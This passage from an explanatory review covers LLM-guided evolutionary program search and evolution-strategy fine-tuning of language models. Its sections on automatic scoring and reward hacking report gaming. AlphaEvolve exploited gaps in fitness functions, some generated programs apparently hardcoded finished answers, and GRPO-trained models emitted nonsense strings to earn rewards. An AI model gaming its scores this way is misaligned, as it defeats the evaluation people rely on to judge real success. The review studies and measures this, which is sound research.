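Both findings could be correct, because the value of selection depends on how much a model can do in one attempt. Suppose a good program needs three changes, each of which improves the score, and the model makes any particular one with probability 1/10. Independent sampling must produce all three in the same attempt, which takes 1,000 tries on average. If selection preserves each change while the model searches for the next, about 30 tries are enough. But if a better model makes all three changes in half its attempts, independent sampling takes only two tries on average, and selection helps very little.

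The matrix multiplication program took 15 mutations. If each had an even chance of success, getting all 15 at once would take about 33,000 tries on average, compared with 30 if they were made one at a time. This may explain why evolution helped there and made less difference in shorter searches. The calculation is rough, since a strong model can plan several changes together and some changes may not raise the score on their own.

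Building on earlier programs seems to help even without selection. On the nine mathematical problems, sequential sampling beat independent sampling on four, tied on three and lost on two, although it produced fewer programs. Choosing the best programs as parents, as ShinkaEvolve does, gave no clear further improvement at this budget.

The quality of the model also affects the results. Georgiev and colleagues compared an expensive model with one that cost 15 to 30 times less. On an easy problem, the cheap model needed about twice as many calls but still cost less overall, and it beat the published record for a few dollars. On the harder Nikodym problem, it couldn't find the most elaborate constructions. Mixing in some suggestions from a cheap model sometimes worked better than using only the expensive one, perhaps because it added variety.

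Many of the programs also use selection internally. When a language model writes a search method that tests a million candidates and keeps the best, the search still depends on trial and error, even if the model wrote the program in a single attempt. The February study measured only the value of selection among programs. For that kind of selection, the evidence suggests that the model and the people who set up the problem usually contribute more than selection does, though long chains of improvements are probably an exception. Because the model learned what a sensible change looks like from code that people wrote, its successes are little evidence of what blind variation can achieve.

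### Open systems

Outside researchers can now run similar searches cheaply. In *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026) used OpenEvolve, a free system modelled on AlphaEvolve. They tried to put as many ones as possible into a table of zeros and ones without any three rows and three columns having ones in all nine places where they cross. With 11 rows and 21 columns, they reached 116 ones, which others had already proved to be the maximum.

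The researchers settled three such cases exactly and gave lower bounds for 41 more, for $15 to $30 each. They knew of no earlier lower bounds for those 41 cases, but several of the new bounds differ from the best known upper bound by at most 1, and many may be the best possible. OpenEvolve matched the known answer in four of seven cases that had already been solved. Two of the seven programs that reached a known or proven maximum did little more than print a finished table, so the language model had apparently written the solution directly into the code.

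### Dependence on an automatic score

Language models often make mistakes, and these systems work because a program can detect them. Even if 99 out of 100 suggestions are useless, the search succeeds as long as the good one gets the best score. This restricts the method to problems that a computer can grade, so Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that need manual experiments. In the Ramsey problem, a single valid network proves a lower bound, but an upper bound requires a proof that no larger valid network exists.

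A score has to reflect progress towards a solution as well as whether one has been found. In one of the 67 problems, the goal was to arrange cylinders so that they all touched one another. Counting the touching pairs would have been a correct score, but Georgiev and colleagues got faster and better results by measuring the distances between the cylinders, which rewards small movements in the right direction.

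Evolutionary searches that use language models still exploit flaws in their fitness functions. Some of the mathematical problems required a function to be positive everywhere, but the scoring program tested it only at selected points. AlphaEvolve exploited such gaps instead of finding real solutions. It also exploited unreliable answers when a cheap language model was part of the scoring. Users can ask a model to grade qualities such as simplicity, but the search may then find programs that get high grades without having those qualities.

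### Evolving prompts and agents

The same loop can improve the instructions a model receives. In AlphaEvolve, the model can suggest instructions for its own prompts, and the system evolves these in a separate database. When Novikov and colleagues switched this feature off, the search for faster matrix multiplication did worse.

Other researchers evolve agents, which are programs that call a language model repeatedly to carry out a task. A self-modifying agent edits its own code, and they keep the versions that perform better. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) applies the idea to formal mathematical proofs, which software can check exactly. Scores on most agent tasks are much less reliable, because the same agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

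Gideoni and colleagues measured the effect of this on agents that answered questions from a mathematics competition. Two evolutionary systems and independent sampling each searched for a good agent, scoring candidates on 30 questions, each asked three times. Every winning agent's accuracy fell by more than 10% on the next year's questions. A simple agent asked the model each question several times and took the most common answer. Its accuracy fell by only about 5%, and it did better than all the winners.

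The new questions were probably harder, but chance also played a part. By the researchers' figures, the accuracy of an agent scored in this way varies by about 2 percentage points between evaluations, so the luckiest of 50 equally good agents would appear about 5 points better than it is. When the researchers retested the most promising agents with more repetitions, one found by independent sampling did about as well as a majority vote over ten answers.

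## Evolution strategies applied to language models, 2025 to 2026

Systems such as AlphaEvolve change the programs that a language model writes without changing the model. An evolution strategy (ES) can change the model's weights by adding random noise to them and moving them towards the versions that score well. Until 2025, few researchers tried this on models with billions of parameters, because calculations suggested it would be impractical.

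With 30 noise vectors and 7 billion parameters, the expected cosine between the ES update and the true gradient is √(30/7,000,000,000), or about 0.00007, which puts the update within 0.004 degrees of perpendicular to the gradient. If the loss surface were a round bowl, 500 such updates would reduce the squared distance to the bottom by about 0.0002%. Raising the cosine to 0.7 would take about 7 billion evaluations per update.

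### Thirty noisy copies

Qiu and colleagues nonetheless used ES to fine-tune language models, in a paper released in September 2025 and revised in February 2026. Fine-tuning is further training of a model that gradient descent has already trained on a huge amount of text. In each generation, they make 30 copies of the model, add noise with a standard deviation σ of 0.001 to every weight, and test each copy on a set of problems. They then normalise the scores, expressing each one in standard deviations above or below the average of the 30. As in the earlier work on robots and Atari games, they average the noise vectors, weighted by score. Here they multiply the result by α, which is 0.0005, to get the update.

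Thirty copies of a large model would take a lot of memory, so the method stores only a random seed for each. It generates the noise from the seed one layer at a time, adds it to the weights, tests the model, then regenerates the same noise and subtracts it. Training therefore needs little more memory than running the model, whereas backpropagation must also store gradients and intermediate values.

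Qiu and colleagues call this the first successful use of ES to fine-tune all the weights of a model with billions of parameters. Whether it was the first depends on what counts as ES. In 2023 Sadhika Malladi and colleagues introduced MeZO, which fine-tunes language models by testing one random direction at a time. Sarkar and colleagues say MeZO's gradient estimate can be viewed as inspired by ES.

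### Arithmetic puzzles and mathematics tests

The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 100, 50, 6 and 3 can make 950 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. The researchers trained on 200 puzzles and tested on 2,000 others. They compared ES with reinforcement learning methods, which sample answers from the model and use backpropagation to make the good ones more likely. One of these, GRPO, judges each answer against other answers to the same question.

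On a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, ES reached 60.5% accuracy, compared with 43.8% for the best reinforcement learning run. In the first version of the paper, the best reinforcement learning run reached 32.5%.

The comparison was fair in some respects. Every method could sample the same number of answers, and ES needed no additional computation for backpropagation. ES used the same settings for every model, while the researchers tried four combinations of settings for the original reinforcement learning methods and kept the best for each model. But the run that reached 43.8% used a different software library with its default settings for mathematics. Including that run in the comparison cut the lead of ES from 28 points to about 17, and further tuning might have cut it more.

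ES had no clear lead on standard mathematics tests. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model began at 53.0% on the MATH500 test. Three versions of it trained with ES scored between 76.6% and 80.6%, and three public models trained with reinforcement learning scored between 78.0% and 80.6%. One of the reinforcement learning models had trained on different data, so this comparison is also rough. Still, it's surprising that such a simple search came close to methods that specialists had refined for these tests.

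Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison at Berkeley in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, using Qiu and colleagues' ES code but choosing their own GRPO software. The table gives each method's best accuracy, in per cent, on two small models.

| Task | Qwen 1.5B, ES | Qwen 1.5B, GRPO | Llama 1B, ES | Llama 1B, GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Countdown | 53.0 | 56.4 | 15.2 | 37.6 |
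| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 77.4 | 80.4 | 55.2 | 53.8 |
| MATH | 59.1 | 63.2 | 32.2 | 35.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 15.2 | 18.2 | 5.6 | 5.9 |

GRPO did better in seven of the eight comparisons. Abdi and colleagues describe ES as within 3 to 4 points of GRPO, which is roughly true except for Countdown on the Llama model, where the gap is 22 points. They think their result may differ from the other paper's because of the GRPO software, the settings or the way of testing. The two papers are good evidence that ES can compete with reinforcement learning at fine-tuning, but not that it is generally more accurate.

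### Reward hacking and stability

Qiu and colleagues also claim that ES is less prone to reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way nobody intended. They rewarded models for giving answers close in length to the shortest correct one. Models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols unless the researchers added a large enough penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour. Models trained with ES never did, even without a penalty.

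They offer a plausible reason. ES improves the average score of many slightly different versions of a model, so it gains little from a trick that fails when the weights change slightly. GRPO varies its answers one token at a time, which gives it many opportunities to produce by chance a symbol that earns a reward.

The evidence is thin, however, because the training set had only two questions, one asking for 3 + 5 and the other whether penguins can fly, and the test set had eight. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), some of them from the same laboratory, warn in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* that ES can also reward the wrong behaviour. They wanted a model to recognise which trivia questions it could answer. If the score rewards only accurate self-assessment, a model can do well by answering every question wrongly and saying that it doesn't know, so they also gave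 credit for correct answers.

Qiu and colleagues report that GRPO's rewards varied 15.5 times as much between runs as ES's. That figure matches the ratio of GRPO's most variable acceptable setting to the steadier of the two ES settings in their table. For the settings with the highest rewards, the ratio is about five (standard deviations of 0.038 for GRPO and 0.008 for ES). ES still looks steadier, but each setting had only four runs.

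### Why thirty copies can be enough

In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) found that ES often improves the parent model even when almost none of the 30 copies is better than the parent. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown and small Sudoku puzzles, using the same 800 problems throughout. Early in training, many copies beat their parent. Later, nearly every copy was worse, yet the parent kept improving.

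This is possible because the update is much shorter than the distance from the parent to a copy. Each copy lies about σ√d, or 84 units, from its parent, where d is the number of parameters. Averaging 30 vectors cancels much of the noise, so an update moves the parent only about 7.6 units.

Suppose that moving 84 units lowers a copy's score by 10 points on average, and that the copies' scores have a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of 30 copies will then score about 8 points below the parent. If the damage grows with the square of the distance, as in Dailey and colleagues' model, the shorter update does 1/120 as much damage, or under 0.1 points. Its expected gain before subtracting that damage is 0.5 points, because α is half of σ. The parent therefore improves by about 0.4 points, even though every copy scored much worse than the parent.

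The copies' scores remain useful because the damage is nearly the same for all of them. In 7 billion dimensions, the lengths of random noise vectors typically differ by less than one part in 100,000. Subtracting the average score removes the shared damage and leaves the differences that depend on each vector's direction. To check this, Dailey and colleagues tested 300 noise vectors at several lengths and found that those that did relatively well at small lengths also tended to do so at larger ones.

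With less noise, some copies did beat the parent, but training made much less progress because the differences between copies were too small to measure reliably. Moving only in the best copy's direction, by the same distance as a normal update, also worked less well than averaging. On a linear landscape, averaging 30 copies gives about 2.7 times as much progress as following the best of the 30, for a step of the same length.

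This explains how an update can help when no copy does, but it doesn't fully explain why movement in irrelevant directions does so little harm. The update moves about 15,000 units in those directions for every unit in the right one. Moving in most of them must barely change the score, at least for the task in question. The measurements partly support this. Adding random noise to the original model hardly changed the average score, but adding it after 100 updates consistently lowered the score.

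Other work suggests that only a few kinds of change matter much in fine-tuning. *Neural Thickets* (2026) cites a study in which adjusting only 13 parameters taught a model mathematical reasoning, and another that found that a small number of directions account for most of the improvement. *How Low Can You Go* (2026) describes a method that can reduce the number of trainable values to one, and reports that it keeps most of the improvement from full fine-tuning. If 1,000 directions mattered, 30 noise vectors would give a cosine of 0.17 within them, over 2,000 times the figure for all 7 billion. These results are strong evidence that the parameter count overstates the difficulty, but adjusting 13 well-chosen values can teach a model a task only because its billions of other parameters already contain most of the ability.

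The method may need even fewer than 30 copies. With two, normalisation turns the scores into +1 and −1 unless the copies tie, so a difference of one question in 200 has as much influence as a difference of 50. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that training with two copies collapsed when each answer was graded only pass or fail, but recovered when the researchers switched off normalisation. They tested Qwen models with up to 7 billion parameters on school mathematics and on classifying questions.

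### Forgetting earlier skills

Directions that don't matter for one task may matter for another. Abdi and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown and repeatedly tested it on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a short description. With ES, Countdown accuracy levelled off after about 200 updates, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling and ended about 10% below its best. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable.

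After 500 updates, the ES model's weights had moved about a thousand times as far from their original values as the GRPO model's. GRPO left about 95% of the weights almost unchanged, while ES changed most of them.

The size of the updates implies a large drift. With Qiu and colleagues' settings, each update moves a model of this size about 3.5 units, almost entirely at random. Random steps partly cancel, so 500 of them add up to roughly √500 × 3.5, or 79 units. Movement along the gradient totals at most 0.25 units. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) estimates how far models drift by similarly separating useful from random movement. Since the random movement continues after the score stops rising, stopping earlier should reduce the damage, as should a larger population.

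Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Best Guess*, report an apparently opposite result. They compared a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with ES to a public model trained with reinforcement learning. On three mathematics tests, they counted the problems that each model had gained or lost the ability to solve relative to the original model.

| Test | Gained, ES | Gained, reinforcement learning | Lost, ES | Lost, reinforcement learning |
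| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH500 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 17 |
| OlympiadBench | 56 | 33 | 15 | 49 |
| Minerva | 22 | 16 | 6 | 40 |

Both results could be right. Hayes and colleagues trained and tested on mathematics, whereas Abdi and colleagues tested a skill unrelated to the training. A model's weights can also change a lot without changing its answers much, if most of the change is in flat directions. Abdi and colleagues measured only one earlier skill on one small model, so their result doesn't show how common such forgetting is. But it is a good reason to test unrelated skills before using a model trained this way.

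### Many attempts at one problem

The main interest of Hayes and colleagues was how often a model solves a problem if it can try several times. This matters when a program can check the answers, as in a search for mathematical constructions. If c of n sampled answers are correct, they estimate the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds as

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. With 2 correct answers out of 10, for example, three attempts succeed with a probability of about 53%.

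Two models that score the same with one attempt per problem can score very differently with several. Suppose one model has a 50% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, while the other always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Both score 50% with one attempt. With ten independent attempts per problem, the first solves 99.9% of the problems and the second still solves 50%.

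Reinforcement learning seems to push models some way towards the second pattern. In Hayes and colleagues' experiments on school mathematics, ES usually matched reinforcement learning at two attempts and did better with more. For the older Qwen models, even the original model overtook the one trained by reinforcement learning when both had enough attempts, but it never overtook the one trained by ES. ES also did better on harder tests and in models with up to 32 billion parameters. Its advantage remained when the researchers took the most common of many answers, which doesn't require a way to check them.

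This is the most promising practical result for ES in fine-tuning, but the laboratory that developed the method ran all the experiments. At the larger model sizes, the reinforcement learning results came from public models whose developers mainly aimed for accuracy on the first attempt. Hayes and colleagues mention newer reinforcement learning methods that train for varied answers, and comparing ES with those would be a harder test.

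### Low-rank noise

Qiu and colleagues kept the population small partly because graphics processors multiply numbers much faster than they fetch them from memory. When a model answers many questions at once, the processor fetches each table of weights once and uses it for all of them. In ordinary ES, every copy has its own weights, so the processor needs a complete new set for each copy.

Sarkar and colleagues' method, EGGROLL, which they introduced in November 2025, avoids this by using noise with a simpler structure. For a table of weights W with m rows and n columns, it draws two narrow tables of random numbers, A with m rows and B with n rows. Each has r columns, where r can be as small as 1. The noise is

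E = ABᵀ / √r,

where Bᵀ is B with its rows and columns swapped. If x is the input to this layer, the noisy copy's output is

(W + σE)x = Wx + σA(Bᵀx) / √r.

The first term uses the same weights for every copy, so the processor can compute it for the whole population together. The second term takes very little computation. For a table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and r set to 1, EGGROLL needs 8,192 random numbers per copy, compared with about 16.8 million for full noise. At large population sizes, EGGROLL trains models with a billion parameters about a hundred times faster than ordinary ES, and reaches up to 91% of the speed of running the model without training it.

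This restriction limits the noise more than it limits what the model can learn, because the update adds the noise from all the copies, and a sum of thousands of simple tables can be as complex as any table of that size. Sarkar and colleagues prove that the updates approach those of ordinary ES as r grows, with an error proportional to 1/r.

"Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale" found EGGROLL competitive with GRPO for fine-tuning language models on reasoning tasks. The paper used recurrent models because they need a fixed amount of memory for each text, regardless of its length, so the processor can run many copies at once.

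### Training from nothing

Every fine-tuning experiment began with weights that gradient descent had already trained, and a few simple changes to those weights could produce large improvements. A network with random weights lacks this advantage. Sarkar and colleagues tested this harder case by training a small recurrent language model from scratch, with population sizes from 2 to 1,048,576.

The network used only 8-bit integers. Backpropagation is hard to apply to such a network because rounding either erases a tiny change to a weight or turns it into a jump, leaving no useful derivative. A way to train such networks could be valuable because hardware can process small integers efficiently.

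The trained network scored 3.40 bits per byte on text it had not seen, while a transformer trained with backpropagation and plain gradient descent scored 3.58. The score is the average number of bits needed to record each byte using the network's predictions, so lower is better. Guessing uniformly among all 256 possible bytes would score 8. The first network typically gave the correct next byte a probability of about 9.5%, and the transformer about 8.4%.

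Both models are very weak. In 1951, Claude Shannon estimated that predicting English text from only the preceding letter takes about 3.3 to 3.6 bits per letter, depending on whether spaces count. Good modern language models need less than one bit per byte on ordinary English.

The comparison is also weak evidence about which training method is better, because the two networks had different designs and used different kinds of numbers. The transformer was further disadvantaged by plain gradient descent, which usually works much worse than Adam. With the largest population, ES had to test over a million versions of its network for every update. Still, the result shows that an evolution strategy can train a language model from random weights without any gradient. Sarkar and colleagues found that this requires large populations, and they consider methods that test a single random direction per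 update, such as MeZO, unsuitable for it.
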